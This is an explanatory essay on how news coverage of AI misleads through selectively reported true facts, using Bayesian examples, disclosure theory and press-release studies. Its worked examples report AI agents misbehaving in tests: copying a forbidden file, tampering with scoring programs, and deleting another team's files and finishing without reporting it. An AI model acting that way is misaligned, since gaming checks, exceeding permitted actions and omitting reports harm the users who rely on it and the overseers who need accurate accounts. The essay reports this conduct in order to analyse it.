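# How Reliable Is News Coverage of AI? Selective Stories Built from True Technical Facts

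## How a news story can be true in every sentence and still mislead

A news story about artificial intelligence (AI) can leave readers believing something untrue even when every statement in it is true. This fault is harder to correct than the falsehood that critics often accuse AI coverage of. The coverage includes reports on new systems, tests of those systems, the companies that build them, and their effects on work and daily life. Few readers see the technical papers or company documents behind these reports, so they depend on reporters to pick out what matters and on editors to keep it.

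Much of the coverage concerns language models, which are AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text and then train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. An AI agent is a language model set up to take actions, such as running code or using websites, over many steps. When developers release a new model, they often publish a system card, a report that describes their tests of the model and the risks they know of.

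### Two senses of accuracy

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent 500 times in a simulated office with dummy files. In four runs, the agent copies a file it had been told not to copy. In all four, the testers had also told it to finish the job no matter what. The developer reports all this in the system card, and a newspaper prints: "An AI agent copied a file against its instructions, its developer disclosed on Tuesday. Thousands of offices already use the agent."

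Both sentences are true, but a reader will still come away thinking that the agent takes files in real offices, perhaps often. The test doesn't show that this happens at all, let alone how often. The story has **sentence-level accuracy**, meaning that each statement is true on its own. It lacks **story-level accuracy**, which also requires that the belief an ordinary reader takes from the whole story be true.

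The same test could mislead in the opposite direction. A rival paper might write that the agent followed its instructions in more than 99 per cent of trials, which is equally correct, and a reader might conclude that it can safely handle payroll unsupervised. Five hundred runs on dummy files cannot establish that. A story can also contain a false sentence, such as one that gets the day of the announcement wrong, and still give readers an accurate picture. Newspapers' corrections mostly fix individual sentences. The accuracy of the overall picture is harder to check because it depends partly on what readers already know. An engineer who knows how developers run such tests would infer less from the first report than someone who doesn't. But accuracy at this level is still a matter of fact, and researchers can test it by asking people what they believe after reading the story and comparing their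 answers with the system card.

True sentences lead readers to a false belief mostly through **implicature**, which is what a statement suggests without asserting it. Readers pick up the suggestion because they assume the writer included the statement for a reason. The philosopher Paul Grice, who coined the word, gave the example of a professor who recommends a student for a philosophy post by mentioning only his good English and regular attendance. The letter never criticizes the student, but its readers infer that he is weak at philosophy. The sentence about thousands of offices works in the same way, because readers assume it appears beside the copied file because the two are connected.

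**Framing** is presenting facts in a way that emphasises one aspect or interpretation. For example, "four violations" and "99.2 per cent compliance" describe the same result. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking explains a related term, paltering, as picking out true statements to persuade someone of a false conclusion. Selective reporting is broader than paltering because it doesn't require an intent to deceive. It means publishing some of the known facts by a rule that favours one conclusion, and that rule can be an innocent one, such as "lead with whatever is surprising".

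### How a technical story is made

A technical story passes through several people, and each can leave out something true. It usually starts with a paper, a tip, a company announcement or an email from a publicist. Whoever sends it has already decided which result comes first, and a result that nobody pitches may never become news. The reporter then reads as much as the deadline allows and calls the people who will answer, so the story can omit the conditions of a test or the views of an expert who was slow to reply. The opening sentence has room for the finding but seldom for the method, so a detail such as the fact that the test took 500 runs can end up in the ninth paragraph, where an editor who needs space cuts it. Someone else writes the headline from the edited draft, perhaps without having seen the system card. Other outlets then syndicate or rewrite the story, shorten it again, and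 may never open the original document. If the original story is later corrected, every copy has to be corrected too.

The problem can start in the research paper itself. In *Highbrow climate misinformation*, the philosopher Joseph Heath follows an estimate by the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig of what climate change will do to economic output. Their introduction gives a fall in output of 46 per cent by 2100. They don't specify until page 39 that this means 46 per cent below what output would have been without climate change, not 46 per cent below today's level. The projections behind such studies still have the world economy growing. An opinion piece in the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, told readers that climate change would knock a third off the world economy, which sounds like a future poorer than the present. Anyone who read only the abstract and introduction would probably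 have made the same mistake. But it was avoidable. Heath credits a VoxEU article on the same kind of estimate with stating the comparison in the text and explaining it again in a footnote.

### Do news media make things up?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in December 2022 that news media very rarely invent facts. He wrote that they mislead by directing attention to some true facts and leaving out others that contradict them or put them in context. He applied this to both the New York Times and Infowars, Alex Jones's conspiracy site, without suggesting that the two are equally bad. Many readers thought he was plainly wrong and sent counterexamples. A week later, he answered eight of them in *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying*.

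Alexander deleted an earlier blog when the New York Times threatened to reveal his identity, as Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* recounts, and the Times later ran a critical article about him. In a comment reproduced in Assistant Village Idiot's *More on Slate Star Codex* (2021), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found no false statements in the article but objected to its insinuations: "you could make anything sound shady with this exact same rhetorical toolkit." This experience gave Alexander reason to think about deception by true statements, and may have made him too quick to see it.

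The hardest case his readers raised was the Sandy Hook school shooting, which Infowars had called a hoax and over which Jones had lost a $965 million defamation verdict. One reader linked an article headlined "FBI Says No One Killed At Sandy Hook", and Alexander looked at it. An FBI crime report did list no killings in the town that year, because it used figures from the local police, while the state police had investigated the shooting. In his account, Infowars found a real oddity and invited its audience to draw a repugnant conclusion. This is his weakest answer, because it covers only one article, and the reader's complaint included the allegation that the bereaved parents were actors. The headline is also false, since a gap in a table is not a statement by the FBI that nobody died. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten added that a court in one of the Jones cases had entered a default judgment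 against him after he abused the pre-trial exchange of evidence, and had presumed that his defences lacked merit.

His example of the New York Times and Iraq is stronger. Before the war, the paper reported that a defector, Adnan Ihsan Saeed al-Haideri, described working on secret weapons facilities, and that government experts found his information reliable. Later reporting suggested that al-Haideri had been lying, but he had said it, and the experts had vouched for him. A sentence that reports what a source said is true even if the source is wrong, and readers tend to remember the claim better than the attribution.

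Another reader had complained of lies about vaccine deaths. Alexander searched for an example and found an article in the Daily Sceptic, a British website, about a real poll in which 7.9 per cent of respondents reported a death in their household from the COVID vaccine and 3.5 per cent reported one from COVID itself. He guessed that people had misunderstood the question, and noted that the result would imply several million deaths that no morgue or agency had recorded. A commenter who checked the data found that in a batch of 500 responses, 36 people reported a household death from the vaccine, but 20 of them also planned to get more COVID vaccines. Forty of the 500 had finished the survey in 17 seconds or less. The Daily Sceptic had accurately reported a poll that was nearly worthless as a count of deaths.

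Alexander conceded that outright invention does happen, and that an Infowars article contained a fake history of the Illuminati, which its writers had copied from older sources. According to Scene Wiki's *The Media Very Rarely Lies*, an index to the blog, he also later admitted getting details wrong about a graph of miscarriages in his original post, but stood by his overall reading of it. Hanania goes further than Alexander in *Why the Media is Honest and Good*, defending the American press as one of the country's more honest institutions.

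The most common complaint was that Alexander had defined "lie" so narrowly that his thesis became trivial. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten observed that an article could call John a murderer, offer as its only evidence that John seems the type, and still not count as lying. Other commenters replied that the distinction is useful, because someone who knows that a newspaper will omit and rearrange facts but not fabricate them can still learn a lot from it. The two camps largely agree about what newspapers do. The exchange does not prove Alexander's claim that the media lies "very rarely", because he examined contested cases one at a time, several of them the first suitable result of a web search, and did not count fabrications in a sample of ordinary stories. His cases do establish that outlets with terrible reputations can do much to mislead readers with true material.

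### Bounded distrust

Alexander had already argued in his essay "Bounded Distrust" (audio version, SSC Podcast, 2022) that people can learn from a source of this kind if they know which rules it will not break. He imagines a liberal who distrusts Fox News and sees it report, over live footage, that a gunman has shot twenty people at Yankee Stadium. The viewer believes the report, and should, because although Fox may slant its coverage, faking a massacre would go far beyond anything it has done.

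Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who was then writing weekly reviews of COVID news, accepts the core of this in *On Bounded Distrust* (2022) and explains why the stadium report is credible. It makes a specific physical claim, people would soon find out if it were false, and Fox would suffer heavily for the error. The report also runs against the channel's political interest. If there were no footage and the story came from a channel that would welcome it, his confidence would drop from near certainty to about 95 per cent.

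Mowshowitz objects to Alexander's assurance that everyone knows where the lines are. He says he doesn't know, and that people who feel sure often disagree. He also thinks the lines have moved: the old rules largely held in 1995, and a person might still have believed in them in 2015, but by 2022, after the pandemic, news organisations mostly no longer kept to them. This is a judgement from experience, and a reader who remembers the older press less fondly could reject it without weakening his point about uncertainty.

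Mowshowitz and Alexander disagree about a Washington Post article linking Abraham Lincoln with Karl Marx. Its author wrote that Lincoln was regularly reading Marx, on the basis that Marx wrote for a newspaper Lincoln read. Mowshowitz compares this to calling himself, as a child, a reader of the columnist William Safire because he read the New York Times. A published rebuttal found it unlikely that Lincoln even knew who Marx was. Mowshowitz considers the statements in the body of the article literally true, though in places only barely, and the article as a whole propaganda. Alexander saw it as a light human-interest item, of a kind that everybody knows to discount. Mowshowitz answers that he would expect the same standard in coverage of a pandemic or an election. He seems right, since readers can't tell from the page which articles to discount. Even so, he expects that in practice he and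 Alexander would believe nearly the same reports.

Bounded distrust justifies limited confidence in news coverage of AI. If a newspaper attributes a figure to a system card, the figure is very probably in the system card. But whether it supports the impression the story gives depends on how likely a reporter would have been to find such a figure even if that impression were false.

### Highbrow misinformation

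Heath coined the term "highbrow misinformation" for misleading claims that circulate among educated people and reach them through respectable outlets. Typically the text contains the accurate version, but the framing leads most readers to misunderstand it. His main example is a Guardian headline: "Just 100 companies responsible for 71% of global emissions, study says." The underlying database tracks producers of oil, gas, coal and cement, many of which are states or state-owned enterprises. Investor-owned corporations accounted for less than half of the emissions, and only two of the ten largest emitters were private. A careful reader could learn this from the article, but most people take "companies" to mean private corporations. Heath reports meeting activists and academics who want to nationalise the fossil fuel industry because of this misreading.

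In Persuasion's *How to Confront Highbrow Misinformation*, the philosopher Dan Williams extends the idea beyond climate to subjects such as the gender pay gap. Kelsey Piper has since applied it to the claim that AI systems merely predict the next word, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. Williams does not conclude that readers should abandon established institutions. In nearly all his examples, experts, officials or professional journalists working inside those institutions exposed the problem, and critics in alternative media mostly drew on their work.

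### Errors, inventions and intent

Some stories are false. The Daily Howler's *the fraudulence comes to fergus falls* (2018) lists notorious fabricators, including Claas Relotius at Der Spiegel, Jayson Blair at the New York Times and Stephen Glass at the New Republic. Honest mistakes are more common. The journalist David Wallace-Wells, writing about a different climate study, asked readers to imagine today's world with an economy half as big. The study had compared future incomes with what they would be without climate change, so Heath counts this as a misreading. Adding context elsewhere in the article would not correct it.

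A reporter can mislead by selection without meaning to. In June 2024 many outlets ran stories about "cheapfakes", videos that deceive through cropping or mislabelling, which in this case made President Biden look confused. Reason's *The Great Cheapfakes Caper* examines the opening sentence of one such story in the Washington Post and finds every word of it true. Some of the clips were deceptive, but Biden was also in decline, and a story that dwelt on the clips while implying that nothing was wrong with him left readers misinformed. It is hard to tell from the text alone whether the reporter set out to dupe people or was too sure of the answer to notice the problem. Heath suspects intent at the Guardian because the paper used the same wording again for a later edition of the data. Such repetition is better evidence than any single article, though habit could also explain it. Williams describes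 how a whole newsroom can go wrong in good faith when colleagues share a bias, because they miss slips that colleagues with different biases would catch.

He also warns, in a passage that Reason quotes, against using "misinformation" for everything that leaves people misinformed, because cherry-picking and omission are so common that the word would become useless or critics would apply it only to their opponents. Every story leaves something out. An omission matters when the missing fact would change what the reader believes. In the invented office test, the dummy files and the order to finish the job at any cost would change what the reader believes, but the name of the developer's head of safety would not.

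## What a reader can infer from facts that someone chose

A reader can use probability theory to calculate exactly how far a true fact that a reporter selected should change their mind. The reader needs two competing hypotheses and an estimate of how probable the published story would be under each.

### Bayes' rule for a news report

Suppose a reader wants to know whether an AI agent cheats often (hypothesis A) or hardly ever (hypothesis B). The reader's odds are the probability of A divided by the probability of B. Someone who thinks the two equally likely has odds of 1 to 1, and someone who thinks A four times as likely has odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, multiplies these odds by a single number:

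odds after the report = odds before the report × P(report | A) / P(report | B)

P(report | A) is the probability of the report if A is true. The fraction is the **likelihood ratio**, or how many times more probable the report is under one hypothesis than under the other. A ratio of 8 turns odds of 1 to 1 into 8 to 1, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

This formula should compare how likely the reporter would be to publish the story under each hypothesis, given how the reporter chooses stories. Suppose a newspaper reports that an agent cheated on Tuesday, and the reporter looked through some number of days to find one to write about. If the reporter would have found something similar whether the agent was good or bad, the ratio is close to 1, however striking the fact. A reader can easily make the mistake of comparing how often a good agent and a bad agent would cheat on any given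 day. That comparison would be correct for someone who had picked Tuesday in advance and then watched.

### Ten flips of a biased coin

Zack M. Davis's blog post *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019) works this out for a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. A reader starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely. Someone who never makes false statements flips the coin ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads.

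If the reporter chose those three flips beforehand and would have reported them whatever they showed, each head is twice as probable from the heads-biased coin as from the tails-biased one. The likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the reader should now be 89 per cent sure that the coin favours heads. But if the reporter mentions every head and nothing else, the same report means that the other seven flips were tails. Those seven tails favour the tails-biased coin by a factor of 128, so the odds that the coin favours heads become 8 to 128, or 1 to 16, and the reader should be only 6 per cent sure.

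Davis considers only these two rules, but a third is closer to how a reporter looks for examples. The reporter searches the ten flips for heads and reports any three, chosen at random if there are more. The heads-biased coin yields at least three heads 99.7 per cent of the time, and the tails-biased coin 70 per cent of the time. The ratio is about 1.4, so a reader who thought the two coins equally likely should now put the probability of the heads-biased coin at 59 per cent. The report is weak evidence under this rule because either coin would usually produce enough heads for it.

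Readers who know the rule a reporter uses to choose facts can always correct for it, but readers who are wrong about the rule can be misled, and the danger grows with the amount of material the reporter can choose from. A coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time will still produce about 100 tails in ten thousand flips. A reporter whom everyone believed to be impartial could list only those tails and convince the public that the coin nearly always lands tails.

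### Three cheating runs

The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI agents. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating here means tampering with the scoring program or crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

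Gray Swan defines a model's cheating rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8 per cent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 had the second highest, at 50.9 per cent. Faisal calls these rates shares of scenarios, which can't be right, since 0.8 per cent of 25 scenarios is a fifth of one scenario.

In a hypothetical test, not one of Gray Swan's, a tester runs an unnamed model 500 times. The model cheats at either Astra's rate or Grok's. A newspaper story describes three runs in which it cheated. At which of the two rates does the model cheat?

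Suppose the reporter drew three runs at random and would have described them whatever they contained. With the worse model, the chance that all three involve cheating is 0.509 cubed, or about 13 per cent. With the better model, it is 0.008 cubed, or about one in two million. The likelihood ratio is (0.509/0.008) cubed, or more than 257,000, so almost any reader who sees three cheating runs should conclude that they came from the worse model.

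Suppose instead that the reporter searched all 500 runs for three examples of cheating. The worse model would have produced about 255, so the search was bound to succeed. The better model would have produced four on average, and at least three about 76 per cent of the time. The ratio is 1 divided by 0.76, or about 1.3, so the three examples, however vivid, should raise a reader's confidence that the model is the worse one only from 50 to 57 per cent.

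The conclusion could reverse if the reporter added that the other 497 runs were clean. The rate would then be 0.6 per cent, which is close to Astra's and far from Grok's. The reader would have the **denominator**, the total number of runs, and would also know that the count is complete. The total alone would not be enough, because "three of the 500 runs" could mean the only three that weren't clean or three picked from 255 such runs.

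Readers rarely know which rule a reporter followed. If a reader is 99 per cent confident that the reporter drew the runs at random and allows a 1 per cent chance of a search for cheating, the likelihood ratio drops from more than 257,000 to about 18. At 90 per cent confidence it is below 3. Three random runs from a model as good as Astra would almost never all involve cheating, so if the model is that good, the story almost certainly came from a search. Even a slight suspicion of a search therefore greatly weakens the story as evidence that the model is worse.

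Faisal notes that the rates have wide confidence intervals, and that the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1 per cent, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. With Opus in Astra's place, the ratio for a random draw could range from about 280 to 76,000, while the ratio for a search would stay between 1.0 and 1.1. Better measurements would therefore barely help a reader whose examples were found by searching.

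### What an omission reveals

A missing fact can also be evidence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, people will disclose even unflattering private information, because their audience would otherwise assume the worst. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument.

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes a laboratory game in which a sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5. The sender may reveal the number or stay silent, but may not lie. A receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when the guess is closer to the actual number.

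If each number from 1 to 5 is equally likely and every sender stays silent, the receiver's best guess is the average, 3. A sender holding 4 or 5 would do better to reveal it. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, and the best guess would fall to 2, so a sender holding 3 would reveal it too. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so a sender holding 2 would also reveal it. Only a sender holding 1 has no reason to reveal it, and the receiver correctly takes silence to mean 1.

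This reasoning can work on a news story. A reader of the story about the three cheating runs might know that the reporter had the full results, wanted to alarm people and had room for one more number. If half of the 500 runs had involved cheating, that reporter would have put the figure in the headline. Leaving out the total suggests that it was too low to be alarming.

But the conditions are hard to meet. Duke University's lecture slides on the theory (2025) list two: the audience knows that the sender always has the information, and disclosure costs nothing. A newspaper reader usually can't tell whether the reporter ever had the total. The developer may have refused to release it, or the reporter may not have thought to ask.

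This kind of doubt stops the unravelling partway. Suppose that the sender in the number game has no number half of the time, and that the receiver knows this. Silence may then come from an uninformed sender, whose unseen number would be 3 on average, or from an informed one hiding a 1 or a 2. The receiver's best guess is about 2.6. A sender holding 3 still reveals it, but a sender holding 2 is now better off silent, because the receiver can't tell whether a silent sender has a low number or none at all.

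Silence is also ambiguous when the audience doesn't know what the sender wants. A missing total means something different if the reporter hoped to reassure people than if the reporter hoped to frighten them. CLS Blue Sky Blog discusses the reverse case, in which senders are unsure what their audience would like to hear and silence may be their safest choice.

In practice, voluntary disclosure is incomplete. Jin and colleagues point out that most restaurants don't display their hygiene grades unless the law requires it, and that universities tend to publicise the rankings in which they do well. They also cite work by Matthews and Postlewaite on sellers who avoid collecting data so that nobody can demand it later. Similarly, a company that never runs a safety test has no result to withhold. Even when the theory's conditions were met in Jin and colleagues' laboratory, senders who stayed silent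 did better than the theory predicts because receivers were too trusting. A reader who treats an omission as informative is probably more careful than most, but should first have some reason to think that the reporter knew the missing fact.

### When many reporters select in the same way

Davis explains that reading several outlets can protect readers from one reporter's choices when other reporters choose differently. If one reporter favours heads and her colleagues do not, her reports will stand out and readers can allow for the difference. But if all of them face the same pressures, their reports will agree and mislead in the same direction, even if each reporter is honest. For example, ten newspapers that each hunted for one case of cheating provide no more evidence about how common cheating is than one newspaper that hunted for and found ten cases.

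To show how social pressure could produce this, Davis invents a society with a Blue and a Green faction. A third of all facts seem to favour Blue, a third Green, and a third neither. In a Green city, people who report more than one Blue fact for every three Green ones come under suspicion. Davis scores the discussion by how evenly it spreads attention over nine relevant facts, three of each kind. The score is 3.17 when attention is perfectly even, 2.58 when partisans suppress every Blue fact, and 3.03 when honest people stay within the limit but don't all pick the same Blue fact. In that last case every fact gets reported, though each Blue fact gets a third of the attention that each of the others does.

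Davis warns readers to be sceptical of these made-up assumptions, and the scoring in particular was chosen for convenience. But the example does show that a community can discuss every relevant fact and still leave its members with a lopsided view. Davis proposes that people be open about how they filter facts, and calls blatant cherry-picking "the best kind" because others can correct for it.

Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023), in *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, simulated how a whole press affects its readers. They represent each event as a number, such as the severity of a hurricane season. The events follow a bell curve with a fixed average and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Zero is the "neutral point", the value people consider unremarkable, and the true average may differ from it. A journalist sees the events in sequence and reports some or all of them. A simulated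 reader starts with a belief about the average and the spread, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each of up to 1,000 reports. The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times for every combination of settings.

When the journalist reported everything, readers ended up close to the truth, so the errors in the other simulations came from the journalist's selection. The readers' weakness is that they treat the reports as a fair sample of events. In the coin example, they would always assume that the reporter chose which flips to report before seeing how they landed.

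The simulations cover three journalistic practices. Hyperbole multiplies every event by a fixed factor, making mild seasons sound milder and severe ones more severe. Extremity bias means reporting only events that are more than a set distance from the neutral point, in either direction. "Fair" reporting, modelled on the habit of giving both sides equal space, pairs each event on one side of the neutral point with one from the other, whatever their real proportions.

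The definitions are precise enough to work out an example. Take a true average of 0.5, a hyperbole factor of 2 and an extremity threshold of 1. A reader who takes the reports for a fair sample will come to believe roughly the following:

| Practice | Believed average | Believed variance |
|---|---|---|
| Everything reported accurately | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Hyperbole | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Extremity bias | 1.09 | 1.6 |
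| "Fair" reporting | 0.18 | 1.1 |

In this example, printing only true but extreme events distorts the average slightly more than doubling every figure does, but doubling does more to distort the reader's sense of how much events vary. Printing only extreme events can also make the world seem too uniform. If the true average is far from the neutral point, nearly all the extreme events fall on one side, and readers may never hear that mild hurricane seasons occur.

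"Fair" reporting pulls beliefs towards whatever society already considers normal. Critics have long faulted climate change coverage for this problem, known as false balance. Yet across all the settings Mohseni and colleagues tried, fair reporting reduced the average error because it partly offset the other two practices, though it brought no improvement on its own.

The errors were largest when the neutral point was furthest from the truth. Mohseni and colleagues see a vicious circle in which mistaken public expectations determine which events count as extreme and where the middle of a debate lies, and coverage selected on that basis leads to more mistakes. AI seems especially prone to this because its abilities have changed faster than many people's expectations of them.

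The researchers then gave the readers confirmation bias, so that they always accept a report that matches their current estimate and are more likely to ignore a report the further it is from that estimate. Extremity bias now divides the public. When the true average is zero, it produces one cluster of reports above zero and another below, with nothing in between. A reader who starts at 1 drifts towards the upper cluster, and a reader who starts at −1 drifts towards the lower. Even two readers with identical beliefs can end up on opposite sides, depending on which reports reach them first. Someone who first hears about several severe cases of a disease may begin to discount the mild ones, and no moderate cases appear in the news to correct that person's estimate.

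Fair reporting changes from helpful to harmful when it is combined with extremity bias and confirmation bias, because it maintains two large clusters of stories and each reader can settle into the nearer one. This was the worst combination of the biases. Hyperbole does not split the public this way because it widens the range of reported events without removing the middle, but it also supplies stories that fit almost any existing belief.

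Mohseni and colleagues present these results as a source of hypotheses to test on real people. The simulated readers never notice that the reports look nothing like a bell curve, never wonder how the journalist chose them, and cannot be confused by contradictory stories. The neutral point stays fixed, whereas real people's expectations shift as they read. The simulations also leave out a partisan press that reports only one side of the neutral point, where the researchers expect fairness rules would help readers. The sizes of the effects depend on the settings the researchers chose. The more secure, qualitative result is that journalists can follow accepted professional practice, report nothing false, and still leave diligent readers badly mistaken.

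They mainly advise comparing an extreme event with the usual range. They note that some outlets have stopped running articles on single scientific studies and ask reporters to survey the whole literature, which takes more time.

### Rare events in a growing pool

Gwern Branwen's essay *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* adds that this kind of selection gets worse as the world gets larger and better connected. Littlewood's law, named after the mathematician J. E. Littlewood, holds that an ordinary person should expect a "miracle" about once a month because so many things happen. Branwen quotes a 1989 calculation that in a population of 250 million, a coincidence that happens to one person in a million each day will occur 250 times a day and close to 100,000 times a year.

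Ten anecdotes about bad behaviour are a reasonable guide to a village of 100 people, but Branwen argues that they are no guide to a "global village" of 10 billion, where ten such incidents will always be available. One of the essay's examples is a wave of bomb threats against Jewish institutions in the United States after the 2016 election. Many people took them as a sign that the result had emboldened anti-Semites, but most of the threats seem to have come from a single hoaxer in Israel.

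In the hypothetical model test, the same three anecdotes quickly become weaker evidence as the pool they were chosen from grows. If a reporter searches 50 runs and finds three cases of cheating, the likelihood ratio in favour of the worse model is about 130, because a model as good as Astra would rarely cheat three times in 50 runs. The ratio falls to about 21 with 100 runs, 1.3 with 500 and 1.01 with 1,000. A story about odd behaviour by a chatbot with millions of users draws on a far larger pool than any of these.

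Branwen suggests, half-jokingly, that publications should give space in proportion to the evidence. A year with 50 fewer murders would get 50 headlines about the people who weren't killed. A writer who spent one page on someone whose dandruff had cleared up would have to spend 100 pages on a study of 100 people for whom the same cure failed. No newspaper could follow such rules, but it could serve the same purpose by printing the total number of cases next to the anecdote, which takes only a few words.

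One well-documented case is enough to show that an AI agent can delete another team's files, though it doesn't show how often this happens. The claim that such anecdotes teach readers "nothing, really" is therefore true only of questions about frequency. As the number of uses grows, a rare failure also becomes more likely to happen to somebody. A fault that occurs once in a million uses poses little risk to any one user, but the company that sells the product can be sure of seeing it, and a regulator should see it too if it is serious.

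### What these models leave out

All of the calculations represent an event only by its result. Mohseni and colleagues acknowledge that a real news report usually contains much more than one value from a distribution. A careful account of three cheating runs might include the agent's instructions and the steps it took. An engineer could learn from these details why the agent cheated, even though the three cases provide little evidence of how often it cheats.

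The cheating example also assumes that every run carries the same risk, but a real model might cheat constantly in one scenario and never in the others. This hardly affects what a reader can infer from examples that someone searched for. If all of the better model's cheating fell in one scenario out of 25, the ratio would still be about 1.3. It matters much more to someone deciding whether to use the model, because a customer whose work resembles the bad scenario could see far more cheating than the average.

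Real readers also consider more than two hypotheses. For example, the reporter may have misunderstood the test, a possibility that would require a different calculation. None of these models deals with wording either. In them, a flip is either heads or tails and a run either involves cheating or does not, but a reporter has to decide what to call it when an agent deletes a file that somebody else was using.

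## Who supplies the facts

Someone else has usually already selected the facts that a reporter chooses from. If a developer runs 500 tests and emails a reporter the results of three, the reporter can describe all three in full and still pass on a selected sample. Readers then have to consider how the developer chose those results as well as how the reporter chose what to include.

Reporters accept this help partly because few have had much time to learn the subject. Cade Metz, a technology reporter, recalls in The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026) that when ChatGPT appeared, he was essentially the only person at the New York Times covering such systems.

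### Press releases

A university issues a press release to win attention for its research. The release gives the reporter a story in plain English, with quotations, that takes an hour to write up. The published story tends to leave out the limits that the researchers attached to their finding.

The best evidence of how press releases affect news coverage concerns health research. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, the papers behind them, and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper by giving more direct advice, making a causal claim from a correlation, or drawing a conclusion about people from work on animals or cells. Depending on the category, between 33 and 40 per cent of the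 releases exaggerated.

*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the analysis with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table shows the share of news stories that contained exaggeration when the press release did and when it did not.

| Type of exaggeration | 2011, release exaggerated | 2011, release did not | 2014–15, release exaggerated | 2014–15, release did not |
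|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The 2011 rates, applied to the number of stories in each group, suggest that 70 to 86 per cent of the exaggerated stories followed a release that already exaggerated, and that reporters added the exaggeration in the rest. The pattern for advice did not appear in the replication, perhaps because exaggerated advice was poorly defined. For example, a press officer who added a warning not to overeat to a release about chocolate's benefits would have counted as exaggerating. The other two patterns held up well, and *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) reported broadly similar results for releases from scientific journals.

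Both university studies are correlational, so they can't establish that the releases caused the exaggerated news. A press officer and a reporter may independently overstate the same finding in the same way. But journalists rely heavily on releases, so the wording probably has some influence on them.

Exaggerating a press release may not make news coverage more likely. In the 2011 sample, 57 per cent of the releases with inflated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Bratton and colleagues found no significant difference either, although they cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. They also describe an experiment in which trainee journalists chose among releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither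 affected the trainees' choices.

Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on scientists, who usually approve these releases and help draft them. The releases may have improved after their paper drew wide publicity. According to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, the share that overstated a causal claim fell from 28 per cent in 2014 to 13 per cent in 2015, though the drop could be a natural fluctuation.

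### Ten minutes with a chatbot

In October 2026 the University of California, Berkeley issued a release headed "Using AI for just 10 minutes erodes your ability to persist at hard things", which called the research a "landmark study" (Cutts, 2026, *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?*). A reader would probably conclude that a short session with a chatbot does some lasting harm to willpower.

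The paper behind it is Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. The researchers recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In the first, everyone got 15 fraction problems. One group had a chatbot for the first 12, already loaded with the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and compared the two groups on the last three problems. Anyone could skip a problem, wrong answers carried no penalty, and pay didn't depend on the score. The second experiment used a similar set of fraction problems, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test.

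| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying answers. After this filter and an attention check, the AI group had lost 3 per cent of its members and the control group 26 per cent. The filter therefore removed more weak students from the control group than from the AI group.

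The second experiment fixed this by testing participants beforehand. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The gap in skipping shrank to 3 points, or about one extra skipped problem for every 11 people, and was no longer statistically significant. Skipping was the paper's measure of persistence, so this experiment, the largest of the three, did not clearly confirm the claim in Berkeley's headline. The researchers did find more skipping among the 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. But those people chose to use the chatbot that way, and the researchers warn that asking for answers did not necessarily cause the extra skipping.

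The reading experiment did find a significant difference in skipping, so the claim about persistence has some support. But Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot, and they write that they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

The biologist Carl Bergstrom criticised the release on Bluesky. He compared the experiment to asking people to dig holes, giving some of them shovels and others trowels, and taking the shovels away halfway through. People who had just lost a shovel might well give up sooner, but nobody would conclude that shovels erode the ability to dig. The analogy is a stronger objection to the headline than to the paper, because Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation among their own. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder.

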